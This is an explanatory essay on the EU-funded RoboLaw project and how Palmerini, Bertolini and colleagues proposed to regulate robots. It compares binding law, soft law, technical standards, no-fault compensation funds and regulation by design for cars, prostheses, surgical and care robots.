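# Erica Palmerini and RoboLaw on how to regulate robots: law, soft law, standards and design

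## What was RoboLaw, and why did it reject a single law for all robots?

RoboLaw was a research project on how European law should deal with robots. It ran from March 2012 to mid-2014 and was coordinated by Erica Palmerini, a scholar of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. The other partners were Tilburg University, the University of Reading and Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. The team included lawyers, philosophers and robotics engineers. According to *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017), it was the first project wholly about law and robotics funded by the European Commission's research programmes. The Commission contributed €1,497,966, according to RoboLaw's *Project Description*. *The Economist* put the whole budget at €1.9 million, in an article excerpted in *Robot jurisprudence* (Siegel, 2014).

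The RoboLaw team published its "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics", or RoboLaw Guidelines, on 22 September 2014 and presented them to the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee two days later. In them, the team answered many questions, including whether a machine that moves along the street should carry insurance, which Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna had raised in its press release for the launch, *Arriva il “libro bianco” sul “diritto robotico”*.

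Palmerini shares credit for the project's ideas with several colleagues. She edited the RoboLaw Guidelines, but others wrote many of the chapters, including Maurice Schellekens, who covered self-driving cars. For the committee, Palmerini and Andrea Bertolini, then a post-doctoral researcher in Pisa, wrote "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe" (the 2014 Parliament paper), which appeared in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* alongside papers by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014). Palmerini's chapters of the paper deal with the choice of legal instruments, fundamental rights, healthcare robots and human enhancement. Bertolini wrote the rest, including the fullest version of the argument against a single law. The 2017 article, which presents the project's main conclusions, has six authors: Ronald Leenes, Palmerini, Bert-Jaap Koops, Bertolini, Pericle Salvini and Federica Lucivero.

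### The tools, and the trouble with timing

Binding law means rules that a court or an authority can enforce, such as an EU regulation or a national statute. Soft law, such as a code of conduct for researchers, guides conduct but has no legal force. A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually voluntary, written by an expert body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or, in Europe, CEN and CENELEC. If a product meets a harmonised standard, which is a European standard requested by the Commission, the law presumes that the product also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Regulation by design builds a rule into the machine, so that breaking the rule is impossible or at least hard.

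Leenes and colleagues place these tools in a scheme from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who listed four things that steer behaviour: law, markets, social norms and "code", meaning the architecture of a technology. Social norms can stop someone from smoking at the dinner table, even where no law forbids it, because relatives would disapprove. A full-height metro turnstile is an example of code because it blocks anyone without a valid ticket.

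The two lists match only in part. Binding law corresponds to law, and regulation by design corresponds to code. Soft law and technical standards fit several categories, because a firm may follow them to win customers, because its profession expects it, or because a judge will later use them to decide what counts as due care. Liability rules are also law, but Leenes and colleagues discuss them under markets because they shift the cost of an accident onto somebody. Robots have no legal capacity to act, so whichever tool a regulator picks must target people. Leenes and colleagues therefore speak of "robotics regulation", aimed at the people who design, build and work with the machines.

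People often complain that legislators cannot keep up with engineers. In the 2014 Parliament paper, Palmerini describes this as a problem of "regulatory connection", a term from the legal scholars Roger Brownsword and Morag Goodwin. Rules have to connect with a technology when it is new and stay connected as it changes. One remedy is to write technology-neutral rules, which mention no particular machine. These last longer, but a manufacturer may struggle to tell what the rules require of a given product.

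Leenes and colleagues consider the complaint that law lags behind technology often lazy, because people make it without checking the law, and existing frameworks often turn out to be fairly robust. Bertolini went further in *RoboLaw* (2014), an essay for the robotics website Robohub, writing that "the law is faster than any technological development". If someone built a time machine tomorrow and the first traveller never came back, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors, and a judge would have to decide the case under some existing rule. Robots are therefore always regulated, but the existing rule can create bad incentives, and leaving it alone is then also a policy. Bertolini remarks that opponents of robots would often do best to hope that legislators do nothing.

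That is a useful corrective, but it doesn't fully answer the worry Palmerini reports from researchers and manufacturers, who say they cannot work out their risks and duties in advance. A judge will always find a rule to apply, but an investor wants to know beforehand which rule it will be.

David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to regulate technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). At first, regulators know too little about a technology's effects to control it well. By the time they know enough, the technology is so established that intervention is expensive or drastic, and sometimes impossible. Legislators who are criticized for being slow can act sooner, but they then have to regulate a technology with less knowledge of its effects.

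Bertolini still favours early action because, he argues, robots will arrive anyway. If strict rules drive European makers out of the market, Europeans will end up using machines built to the standards of countries such as China or South Korea. He concedes in a footnote that this argument fails where a country can effectively ban the product. It also seems weaker where a large market sets conditions on imports, as the EU already did for medical devices and machinery. The argument supports early attention to robots better than it supports lenient rules for manufacturers.

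### Why not one law of robots?

The first argument against a single statute is that "robot" has no agreed definition. In the 2014 Parliament paper, Bertolini considers Merriam-Webster's first definition, a machine that looks like a human being and performs complex human acts. That leaves out robotic vacuum cleaners and most industrial robots. Researchers' definitions are more precise, but each suits its author's field and they contradict one another. Autonomy doesn't distinguish robots from other machines either. A surgeon controls a surgical robot throughout the operation, while a cash machine works unattended and hardly anyone considers it a robot. The word comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and means forced labour; it has never been a technical term in engineering or law.

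So the project described robots along five dimensions instead:

- nature, which runs from a physical body to pure software;
- autonomy, or independence from human control;
- task;
- operating environment;
- interaction with human beings.

Marini (2015), in *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, an Italian review of the RoboLaw Guidelines, counts six categories, the last being a residual one for features that depend on the others. Either way, the scheme classifies robots without defining what a robot is. Leenes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the key feature is the ability to execute a program to carry out a task. By that test, a traffic light is a robot and differs from a driverless car only in complexity. A statute that applied to everything programmable would cover a large part of modern machinery, though the definition may be sound as a concept.

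Even if legislators could agree on a definition of robots, they would still need a reason to treat all robots alike. Bertolini argues that the obvious candidate, that robots act by themselves, is not enough to call for new rules. A vacuum cleaner and a car can both operate unattended, but the vacuum cleaner raises few legal questions, while the car could kill people or save many lives, give mobility to people who cannot drive, and change how cities are built.

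In the Robohub essay, Bertolini allows one exception in principle. A machine with "strong autonomy", able to set its own goals, might force lawyers to ask whether it still counts as a thing. In 2014 Bertolini regarded such machines as science fiction, and thought them a poor aim for engineers because people want robots that do what they are told.

The 2017 article is not entirely consistent about autonomy. Its introduction says that some level of autonomy makes robotics as a whole relevant to regulators, but its later discussion of liability says that social desirability, not autonomy, calls for changing the rules. The two statements are compatible if autonomy is a reason to examine a machine, while the machine's effects are the reason to legislate. That reading fits the rest of the project's work, but the article does not state it explicitly.

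The decision should therefore depend on each application's effect on society and fundamental rights. Bertolini adds economic considerations such as market failure and the effect on competition. In this case-by-case approach, engineers first explained how each class of robot worked, an ethical analysis followed, and lawyers then asked what incentives the existing rules created and whether better ones were available. New law was only one possible result. The project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's research database, says the field is too broad for anyone to claim either that existing law can handle it or that it needs a *lex robotica*, a law of its own.

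### Four machines, four answers

The team applied this method to four kinds of robot, which it chose for their novelty, their likely impact on society and its own engineers' expertise. Bertolini acknowledges that the team left out drones and military robots partly because they fell outside that expertise. The proposals below come mainly from Bertolini's chapters of the 2014 Parliament paper.

| Application | Main problem | Proposed instrument |
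|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | Strict liability may deter makers while the technology is immature | Insurance or a compensation fund, together with technical standards |
| Surgical robots | No rule requires surgeons to train on the machine | A European certificate for surgeons |
| Prostheses | A limb has endless uses, so makers cannot foresee their liability | A no-fault compensation fund, together with technical standards |
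| Care robots | Behaviour is hard to foresee and faults are hard to prove | Built-in recorders; insurance, a no-fault fund or possibly legal personhood |

Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer was liable for damage from a defective product even without fault, and a product was defective if it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect. Nobody knew how much safety to expect of a driverless car. Marini reports two benchmarks from the RoboLaw Guidelines. A car might count as defective if it caused an accident that any human driver could have avoided or, more strictly, one that the best human driver could have avoided. Until the law adopted such a benchmark, makers faced a large risk that was hard to estimate.

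Bertolini proposes separating safety from compensation, which liability law is meant to handle together. Expert bodies would set narrow technical standards, update them often, and certify cars against them. Compensation would come from insurance, in one of two forms. In the first, the owner buys third-party cover and the insurer pays the victim. (Marini has the producer buy the policy, which would shift the cost from the owner to the producer.) But if the insurer can sue the producer, the producer's risk is hardly smaller than before, so Bertolini suggests exempting producers whose cars met the standards. In the second form, the victim claims from their own insurer or a special fund, and has to prove only that a driverless car was involved in the accident. This avoids most of the litigation and gets money to victims faster. It would also exempt the producer.

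The Tilburg team, which carried out the car study, seems to have been more cautious, proposing much less than an exemption. According to CORDIS, it called a chilling effect on manufacturers "a distinct possibility" and recommended seriously considering Sweden's first-party insurance. It also thought such insurance could reduce the effect while product liability continued to encourage manufacturers to make safe cars.

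The evidence for the exemption comes from American aviation. A 1994 statute shielded makers of small aircraft from much litigation, and accidents fell because the users of the aircraft invested more in safety, according to a footnote in the 2017 article. The comparison with fully automated cars is awkward because a pilot can fly more carefully, whereas a passenger in such a car does no driving, so safety would depend much more on technical standards. The same article mentions that in October 2015 Volvo's chief executive promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, so at least one large manufacturer did not find the risk prohibitive.

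For surgical robots, the legal gap concerned the surgeon's training. In the da Vinci system, the project's main example, a surgeon sits at a console and steers four mechanical arms, one of which carries a camera, while a computer filters out hand tremor. Leenes and colleagues explain that the EU directive on medical devices treated this machine no differently from scissors and scalpels. It governed function, design and construction but required nothing of the surgeon, although working with three-dimensional images and arms that move in seven ways takes practice. Any doctor whose hospital owned a robot could operate with it, and doctors told the project in interviews that adequate training and certification did not exist.

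In the 2014 Parliament paper, Bertolini therefore proposes a European certificate. Medical faculties or university hospitals would run a course with theory, simulator training and participation in real operations, ending in an exam. Surgeons would have to take further courses to keep the certificate. The United States had a partial model, in which the da Vinci's manufacturer and the Department of Defense had chosen ten institutions to develop a training protocol. Bertolini wants the rule at EU level because a surgeon who qualified in one member state might otherwise be unable to practise in another.

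Leenes and colleagues argue that because bad surgery can kill, requiring training before an operation may be more appropriate than relying on malpractice suits afterward. They are more cautious about the American lawsuits that accused the manufacturer of training surgeons poorly, because medical suits are common in the United States and it is hard to say whether robots are a special case without examining the claims. I think the interviews and the gap in the directive support the certificate better than the lawsuits do.

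Bertolini also worries about who gets sued. Patients must show negligence to win against a surgeon but not against a manufacturer, so they may blame the machine for the surgeon's mistakes, in a market that already has few manufacturers. Under the proposal, patients would sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for a failure of the machine, and the hospital would then pursue the manufacturer if the robot was at fault. Since the da Vinci can record every command it receives, patients should be able to get that record on request.

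### Palmerini's case for favouring healthcare robots

Three of the four applications belong to healthcare, and in chapter 5.1 of the 2014 Parliament paper Palmerini argues that the law should actively promote such robots. Lawyers mostly treat fundamental rights as limits on technology, and so does Palmerini. If careful design and information for users cannot prevent a robot from violating dignity or privacy, she argues, the responsible course is not to produce it, and a ban or moratorium could reinforce this. But she also uses rights to identify goals. If a technology helps to fulfil a right, that is a reason to give it a more favourable legal regime than other technologies.

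Healthcare robots are a good example. Europe's population is ageing and carers are becoming scarce. Care robots could help older people live independently, prostheses could restore lost functions, and robotic surgery could be more precise and shorten recovery. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers access to healthcare, the rights of the elderly and the integration of people with disabilities, and the EU treaties allow the EU to act on public health. But private investors do not find the sector attractive enough. Palmerini concludes that regulators should provide the missing incentives and give innovators more legal certainty.

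Palmerini wants stricter safety standards for these devices than for robots in general use, because patients are vulnerable and the machines work close to their bodies. Palmerini also points out that clinical trial procedures, which regulators designed mainly for medicines, suit robots badly.

The same rights can be reasons both for and against a technology. A care robot may support an older person's independence while it records their private life, and a prosthesis that connects to the nervous system raises questions of bodily integrity. A list of rights does not determine how much privacy a given gain in independence is worth. Palmerini therefore proposes a process that involves many disciplines and stakeholders early, in line with the EU's policy of "responsible research and innovation". Leenes and colleagues, who repeat much of the healthcare argument, also warn that enthusiasm for new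 technology tends to tilt such trade-offs, so protection of these rights cannot be taken for granted. Marini more bluntly accuses the EU institutions of an "ostrich policy" that considers only the benefits of robotics.

### Where the approach strains

If each class of robot is to have its own rules, someone has to define the classes. Leenes and colleagues ask, without answering, whether regulators should aim at "service robots", "personal care robots" or something as narrow as "non-social personal assistant robots", and whether care robots for the elderly belong with medical robots or with companion robots and toys. Bertolini leans towards narrow classes, at least for technical standards, and complains that one directive covered both surgical gloves and exoskeletons. But the narrower the class, the sooner a new product falls outside it, which brings back the problem of keeping the law up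 to date with technology.

However the law divides robots into categories, some will fit more than one. Robot-ERA, an EU project that Bertolini describes, built one robot for the home, another for the apartment building and a third that goes out into the street to shop, all working together to look after one person. If care robots and small vehicles have different liability rules, it matters which category the third robot belongs to.

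A new statute for each class of robot would also add to the general law rather than replace it. The project's survey of existing law, which CORDIS summarises, found that a robot is already subject to several sets of rules over its lifetime, from those on hazardous substances and product safety to those on the disposal of old equipment, with further rules if it is a toy or a car. The researchers said further study was needed to see where these rules conflict or leave gaps.

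Some issues arise in more than one class of robot. Bertolini notes that driverless cars and robotic limbs raise the same question of who pays when the device malfunctions. He proposes different answers because millions of motorists can share a risk through insurance, while the few users of robotic limbs might find no insurer. Each answer is reasonable for its own device. But if an automated car collided with a car whose driver had a robotic arm, and nobody could tell which device had failed, two compensation schemes would apply to one accident, and somebody would need a rule for dividing the compensation between them.

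RoboLaw rejected a code for robots as such, but its position allows rules that apply to more than one kind of robot. In chapter 2 of the 2014 Parliament paper, Palmerini writes that specific instruments could address either single applications or "clusters of themes", such as liability across several technologies. The 2017 article likewise predicts "a mosaic of general and more specific measures".

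## When are soft law and technical standards enough, and when is binding law needed?

In chapter 2 of the 2014 Parliament paper, Palmerini gives good reasons for regulating robots through soft law but argues that Europe should not rely on it. She wants voluntary rules to guide everyday work and EU legislation to settle matters such as liability and privacy.

### Palmerini on soft law

Robotics teams often span several countries, so no single state's statute fits all of their work, whereas an international body can write rules for everyone. The technology also changes quickly. Palmerini, citing the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, calls soft law "homeostatic", meaning it adjusts to its surroundings. Experts at ISO or CEN can amend an outdated standard without waiting for a parliament. When people in a sector write their own code of conduct, it stays close to their practice and they accept it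 more easily.

Judges consult technical standards when they assess due care, so a manufacturer can use compliance with the relevant standard as a defence. In *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights*, also from RoboLaw, Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues (2013) add that the market can enforce non-binding rules, since customers use them to judge whether a producer is reliable.

A code meant for many legal systems has to avoid whatever those systems disagree about. Palmerini expects such a code either to stay general and uncontroversial or to be limited to technical details of safe design, where agreement is easier. Both kinds of code leave ethical questions open, such as how much a care robot may record about the person it looks after. She thinks ISO is right to concentrate on safety, but she objects to treating its standards as if they also settled how far a robot may interfere with someone's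 fundamental rights.

Compliance is also voluntary, so nobody can count on it. Leenes and colleagues warn that firms may comply only where it suits them, and that end users have the least power to object. They cite research on Canada's drone rules, which found that civil society groups were absent from the process. Palmerini is similarly worried about unelected private rule-makers. She doubts that they will put constitutional values ahead of their own interests, even if they open up their procedures.

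### The nanotechnology code

Palmerini therefore wants a common European framework based on fundamental rights. A voluntary code would give researchers, firms and authorities more specific guidance. The EU would then adopt binding rules on liability, privacy, safety standards and staff qualifications, where the value of the technology and the interests at stake justified them. Since she has just treated standards as an alternative to legislation, she probably means that experts would still write the safety standards, but the law would require firms to follow them.

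Her model for the voluntary code is the code of conduct for responsible nanotechnology research that the European Commission recommended in February 2008 to public authorities, employers, research funders, researchers and interested civil society groups. She argues that a similar code for robotics could make up for its lack of legal force by rewarding those who followed it. In her view, any prototype or product that complies with the code should count as safe and ethically acceptable, and therefore as fit for the European market.

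That is a lot to expect of a recommendation. The 2008 code concerned research, whereas Palmerini's version would also cover finished products and their sale. The legislature would probably have to give the code that effect. *Robots, standards and the law* (Fosch Villaronga and Golia, 2019) cites the EU's Machinery Directive, under which machinery built to harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the directive's requirements. EU lawmakers could extend the same presumption to a robotics code. The code's legal effect would then come from binding legislation, however, and its provisions would have to be precise enough to check. Such provisions would be much harder to write for respect for dignity than for the force of a robotic arm, which an inspector can measure.

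Courts could give the code some weight by treating it as evidence of good practice, but only after somebody had sued, and a judgment about one accident does not admit a product to the market. Fosch Villaronga and Golia suggest that a judge should accept compliance as a defence only if the people affected took part in writing the standard, or if its content respects fundamental rights. This would meet part of Palmerini's concern about legitimacy.

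Public buyers could also prefer products that follow the code, and research funders could require it. That would create the competitive advantage Palmerini hopes for, which is the most plausible part of her claim.

The stronger part of Palmerini's proposal faces a difficulty that Bertolini raises in chapter 8 of the same paper. Binding EU directives require a CE mark on many products before producers can sell them, but the mark does not protect producers from liability if a product later causes an accident. It would be odd if following a voluntary code gave them more protection. Palmerini also does not say who would check that a product followed the code. It would make sense for the EU to enact her proposal, but a code could not achieve it alone.

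### Bertolini's confidence in standards

Bertolini has more faith in technical standards, partly because he is more sceptical of liability law. Leenes and colleagues, drawing on the American judge and scholar Richard Posner, argue that the threat of damages under strict liability gives producers no more incentive to take care than a negligence rule does. It only makes them insure against accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. They add that researchers have not measured any effect of American product liability on product safety. Lawsuits are also expensive and uncertain enough that some victims never sue.

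Bertolini argued that the EU's safety directives were too general to fill the gap. The Machinery Directive, for example, applied to almost any assembly of linked parts with at least one moving part. In 2014 neither ISO nor the European standards bodies had a specific standard for robotic prostheses.

Bertolini would extend the narrow standards he proposes for cars to other devices, such as upper-limb prostheses, and a binding act would require producers to meet them before selling their products. His standards are thus "soft" only in that legislators do not write them, and he and Palmerini are closer on this point than they first appear.

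But as with cars, meeting a demanding standard could also limit or end the producer's liability. This makes Palmerini's question about legitimacy more pressing, because an unelected body would in effect decide when an injured person loses a claim against the producer. Bertolini says lawmakers must first make sure the body is impartial and competent.

### A robotic hand that fails

Suppose a motor fails in a robotic hand and the fingers open. In one case the wearer is holding a glass, which falls and breaks. In another the wearer is driving, loses hold of the wheel and hits a cyclist.

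Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the producer paid if the victim proved the damage, the defect and the link between them. The directive excluded property damage below 500 ECU, the euro's predecessor, so the producer would have owed nothing for an ordinary glass. The crash could cost the producer millions, even though it made the same hand and the same part failed in both cases. The amount owed depends on what the wearer happened to be doing, which the producer cannot predict and an insurer would struggle to price.

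Proving that a prosthesis caused an accident can also be difficult. Bertolini mentions Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian who had lost both arms and wore two prostheses, one of which used signals from his nervous system. The authorities allowed him to drive a specially adapted car, and he died after a crash in 2010. Bertolini does not suggest that a prosthesis caused the crash, but uses the case to show how hard it would be to find out.

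If devices were certified and a no-fault fund existed, the fund would pay in both cases. As in the similar scheme for cars, the device's involvement would be enough, and the fund would refuse a claim only if somebody caused the accident on purpose or the cause was unrelated to the device. Producers would finance the fund through a tax or a percentage of the sale price. States might contribute too, which Bertolini sees as a form of welfare policy for people with disabilities. Victims would usually receive less than a court would award. New Zealand has the most comprehensive scheme of this type, and Sweden and France have more limited ones.

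A levy appeals to producers because it is predictable. In an invented example, a firm sells 1,000 hands a year at €30,000 each. One crash costing €3 million would take a tenth of its annual revenue, and the firm cannot know whether or when that will happen. A 2% levy would cost it €600 per hand, or €600,000 a year, whatever the wearers do. But the firm would have to pay the levy for five years to cover that one crash, so in such a small market the fund may well need public money.

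Bertolini leaves the cyclist's position unclear. He writes that the scheme would remove any risk that the producer of a certified device would be sued, but he explicitly rules out only claims by the user. If the cyclist can still sue, the producer still faces some of the largest claims. If not, the cyclist, who never chose to use the device, loses a legal right and probably receives less money. The fund would also leave some disputes about causes. If the wearer took a bend too fast while the hand worked perfectly, somebody would have to decide whether the accident "involved" the prosthesis.

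The scheme could also weaken the incentive to go beyond the standard. A producer who discovers a flaw that the standard does not cover has little financial reason to correct it before the standard's next update. Bertolini expects reputation to help in competitive markets, and suggests that administrative fines and criminal liability could address some of the remaining problem. But a bad reputation does a manufacturer less harm when patients and hospitals have little choice, as with surgical robots.

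A cap on damages would be less drastic, but Bertolini objects that a high cap would hardly reassure producers and a low one would leave victims without enough compensation.

### The evidence from American aviation

Bertolini cites the General Aviation Revitalization Act, a 1994 American law, as evidence that producers can safely be shielded from liability. He describes it as an exemption for "commercial aircrafts" that rescued an industry close to collapse, but it covered only small aircraft, and only once they were 18 years old.

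Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used that age limit to estimate how liability affects accidents. When a manufacturer pays for an accident, the aircraft's owner bears less of the cost and so has less reason to invest in safety, which economists call moral hazard. Tabarrok reports in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% after the exemption. Modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew seem to explain most of the fall.

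The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the exemption could not change how the planes were designed. This makes the study convincing about owners and pilots, but it also means the study cannot show whether a company would design a new robotic hand as carefully if nobody could sue it. Leenes and colleagues infer from the drop in accidents that producers did not invest less in safety, which the study does not support.

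Applying the result to prostheses raises a further problem. Aircraft owners became more careful because they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer. Under Bertolini's scheme, wearers would still receive compensation from the fund, so they would largely lack the incentive that made flying safer. Bertolini notes that people normally expect no-fault schemes to create moral hazard.

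Other research better supports his claim that liability can hold back useful products. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that liability expenses in American general aviation rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. People kept flying older planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which are more dangerous. Something similar could happen with robots if liability costs keep people using older and less safe equipment. This is a good argument for giving producers some relief, but it doesn't establish how much.

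According to AVweb's *GARA*, the Act shifted considerable liability to other businesses in general aviation. A federal appeals court ruled that a flight manual is part of the aircraft, so a manufacturer who revises the manual may restart the 18-year period. A European exemption for robots would raise a similar question whenever a producer updated a certified device's software.

### Rules with an expiry date

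Leenes and colleagues side more with Palmerini than with Bertolini on soft law in general. They think it should only complement a framework of rights and values and, where possible, fill it in. But they also think legislation has to become easier to revise, and give the cybersecurity of medical devices as an example.

The EU began revising its rules on medical devices in 2008, and the Council and Parliament agreed on a text only in June 2016. By then some implants could process data, communicate with outside systems and connect directly to the internet, which made them vulnerable to attack. Leenes and colleagues complain that the negotiators paid too little attention to this risk. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration had published guidance on the subject in 2005 and 2014. The guidance did not bind manufacturers, so the comparison also favours soft law, at least where speed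 matters.

For cybersecurity, Leenes and colleagues recommend combining legislation with technical standards. Legislation would set general principles and require a high level of security. Independent technical bodies would write the detailed standards, and manufacturers would have to build in security measures and checks when designing the device. This divides responsibilities more clearly than anything in the 2014 Parliament paper. It lets engineers change their methods as attacks change, while the law continues to require protection for patients.

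The approach is a form of what regulation scholars call "smart regulation", in which regulators use warnings, advice and incentives as well as commands, and involve professional bodies and interest groups. They also assess a rule's likely impact, evaluate it periodically, and may add a sunset clause, under which the rule expires on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it.

Leenes and colleagues concede that this flexibility weakens legal certainty, which was one of Palmerini's main reasons for wanting binding law. Someone who buys a prosthesis because a fund will cover accidents needs the fund to exist when the device fails. A sunset clause therefore suits a security requirement better than a right to compensation. Leenes and colleagues also warn that industry may capture the process and that rules nobody enforces will have little effect.

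### When public rules and private standards conflict

Fosch Villaronga and Golia, who cite RoboLaw, argue that public rules and private standards for robots fit together badly. Legislation protects a wide range of interests but is often too abstract for an engineer to apply. Private standards are concrete, but they tend to reflect industry's interests and cover only safety.

Their main example is ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, machines that carry people, and exoskeletons for daily life, but excludes medical uses. It does not define "personal care", and it leaves more specific requirements for children, older people and pregnant women to possible future editions. A wearable robot could therefore meet the standard without anyone checking whether it is safe for a pregnant woman to wear. The standard addresses physical hazards, although a companion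 robot might do more psychological than physical harm.

The standard also gave manufacturers a less demanding alternative to the requirements for medical devices, and some companies offered medical and non-medical versions of similar machines, such as the HAL exoskeleton made by the Japanese firm Cyberdyne. Fosch Villaronga and Golia think the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices ends this, because devices with both medical and non-medical purposes must now meet both sets of requirements. They also complain that people have to pay to read ISO standards, and that certification agencies often check products poorly and bear no responsibility for the result.

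Palmerini worries about private interests when standards bodies write the rules, but companies can influence legislatures too. Starship, which makes delivery robots, helped Virginia write its 2017 law on them. The law gives a robot on a pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian.

Fosch Villaronga and Golia want developers' impact assessments collected in a shared database, so that lawmakers can learn which risks arise in practice and how firms reduce them. They would also give codes of conduct more force through legislation, contracts and the courts, or by publishing lists of companies that follow no code.

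RoboLaw's texts contain a partial reply. Palmerini had already made the complaint about safety-only standards in 2014. Bertolini could cite the defects of ISO 13482 as a reason for narrower standards, since an exoskeleton and a mobile servant have little in common. The periodic evaluation that Leenes and colleagues propose would let lawmakers learn from experience. A compensation fund could also help, because it would receive claims about many different failures and could pass the information to the standards body, although Bertolini does not suggest this.

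The texts cover certification agencies in less detail. Bertolini wants the people who write standards to be competent and independent, but does not discuss who is responsible when an agency issues a certificate it should have refused. If that certificate also prevents a patient from suing the manufacturer, the patient loses a claim because of the agency's mistake. An accident fund would not help someone whose care robot worked exactly as its maker intended but recorded far too much. That person would need the binding privacy rules on Palmerini's list.

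## What can design and real-world testing do that written rules cannot?

In chapter 3 of the 2014 Parliament paper, Palmerini asks engineers to protect people's dignity, identity, health and privacy through the robot's design. Her fallback is not to produce or deploy the robot, possibly backed by a ban or moratorium, but she gives no example of a robot she would stop. Read literally, her test covers any robot that "might" do such harm, which includes almost any care robot with a camera because it might harm someone's privacy. The test makes more sense as a rule for serious harms that nobody has found a way to prevent.

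A ban suits a harm that people understand well. If they do not yet understand it, a moratorium is more suitable because it can be lifted in light of further research. Either would have to cover imports. Palmerini refers to deploying robots as well as producing them, which answers part of Bertolini's worry that strict rules would merely hand the market to foreign makers.

Her broader framework is Responsible Research and Innovation, an EU policy under which researchers and companies work with the people their products will affect, so that the results are ethically acceptable and meet social needs. Leenes and colleagues see it as a response to Collingridge's dilemma, since it brings values into a project while the design can still change. They say a project can either write a framework of values and apply it from the start, for example through a risk assessment, or set up a continuing procedure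 in which the participants work out which values matter. A team building a care robot would start with privacy on its list under the first approach, and would ask residents how they feel about a camera in the bedroom under the second.

Design and real-world testing both depend on who takes part. RoboLaw held three meetings with outside groups between June 2013 and January 2014, and according to CORDIS the one in Munich included insurers, car companies, trade unions, cyborg associations and robotic surgeons. The project also sent questionnaires to user associations, including those of carers and disabled people. But answering a questionnaire gives someone less influence than attending a meeting, and Leenes and colleagues warn that powerful participants can shape how everyone else sees the problem.

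### What engineers can build into a care robot

Care robots collect a lot of information about the people around them. A data protection statute works if the company running the robot obeys it, or if an authority catches the company breaking it. Leenes and colleagues suggest building some of the law's requirements into the machine. Its software could blur faces so that the robot does not process signs of someone's ethnicity or illness. It could also delete data after use and restrict who has access. CORDIS adds encryption and on-screen requests for consent.

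Designing a robot to delete pictures or blur faces removes opportunities for misuse, since nobody can leak a picture that the robot has deleted. It also forces engineers to make choices that a statute can leave open. If a robot has to tell its patient from a visitor, it may need to analyse a face before blurring it. The engineers then have to decide whether the rule applies to analysing faces or only to storing them.

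The same robot may also control other devices in the home. Leenes and colleagues give the example of a smart home built for a man with dementia. The cooker and taps switched off automatically if he left them on for some time, but he could override this. The designers consulted him and adapted the system to him to make him safer without taking away all his control.

Without the override, such a system could restrict people severely. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write on the ethics of care robots, warn of "authoritarian robotics", in which a machine might in effect imprison older people to keep them from danger outdoors. Leenes and colleagues point out that monitoring can also increase freedom, because people may move about more confidently if they know help will come when something goes wrong.

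The override works well for someone who forgot the cooker or wants to simmer a stew all afternoon, but it does little for someone who would switch the cooker back on without understanding the danger. Designers can decide whether an override suits one man by getting to know him, but a manufacturer selling thousands of robots cannot do that for every user. It would need settings that a carer or doctor could adjust, and somebody would have to decide who may adjust them.

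### Who chose the rule, and can anyone refuse it?

A built-in rule is usually very effective because it enforces itself. Leenes and colleagues weigh this effectiveness against the rule's legitimacy, which depends partly on who made it. Their example of a rule with a poor origin is the DVD region code, which the entertainment industry built into players and discs to divide the world into markets, without needing a legislature's agreement. Traffic rules built into an automated car have a better origin because a legislature enacted them.

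A care robot could contain rules of both kinds. Leenes and colleagues imagine an insurer that owns the robot and programs it to nudge people towards a lifestyle the company approves of. Relatives may also want more control than the person being cared for would accept. The insurer or the relatives could get what they want by choosing the robot's settings, without breaking into it.

Users also cannot easily object to a rule if they do not know it exists. Leenes and colleagues expect that robots will not come with a full list of what they allow, so users will find out by trial and error. That is a bad way to learn for somebody who depends on a robot for medication.

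Many legal rules are too vague to program. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, though they can explicitly consent to them. A robot that hands out medication arguably makes such decisions. Leenes and colleagues ask whether its user must consent to every important decision or only once, during setup, and whether visitors must consent too. An engineer can program the robot to record that someone pressed "yes", but if the patient is frail, a person who knows them has to judge whether they consented freely.

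Brownsword raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that people should be able to do the right thing for the right reason, which requires that they could have done otherwise. A machine that makes wrongdoing impossible takes away that choice. In time, people may forget that there was a rule. Leenes and colleagues fear that this could weaken the moral basis of data protection law, but they give no evidence that it has happened.

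The strength of this objection depends on whose choice the machine removes. Automatic blurring mostly restrains the company that runs the robot, and little seems morally lost if a company can no longer choose to keep pictures of patients' faces. Brownsword's argument is much stronger against a cooker that nobody can override, because it restrains people in their own homes, and here the argument supports including an override.

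It would be better to let people refuse a robot's individual functions than to give them only a switch that turns off the whole robot. Leenes and colleagues note that such a switch is a poor substitute because it leaves the user with a machine that does nothing. Someone who objects to being filmed may still need help getting out of bed.

### Some rules have to be built in

Leenes and colleagues argue that robots that clean streets or drive cars have to follow traffic rules, and that their designers must give them the means to do so. But a car permanently programmed to drive on the right cannot enter the United Kingdom, so cars have to be able to adopt the rules of the country they are in and adapt when those rules change.

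Privacy rules raise the same difficulty. CORDIS notes that manufacturers could find it hard to build specific rules into robots for a world market because data protection law differs between the EU and other countries. Circumstances also vary within a country. Engineers could make a drone scramble every face it films, which would protect sunbathers but make the drone less useful in a search for a missing child. Leenes and colleagues note that fixed rules are often too rigid for machines with several uses.

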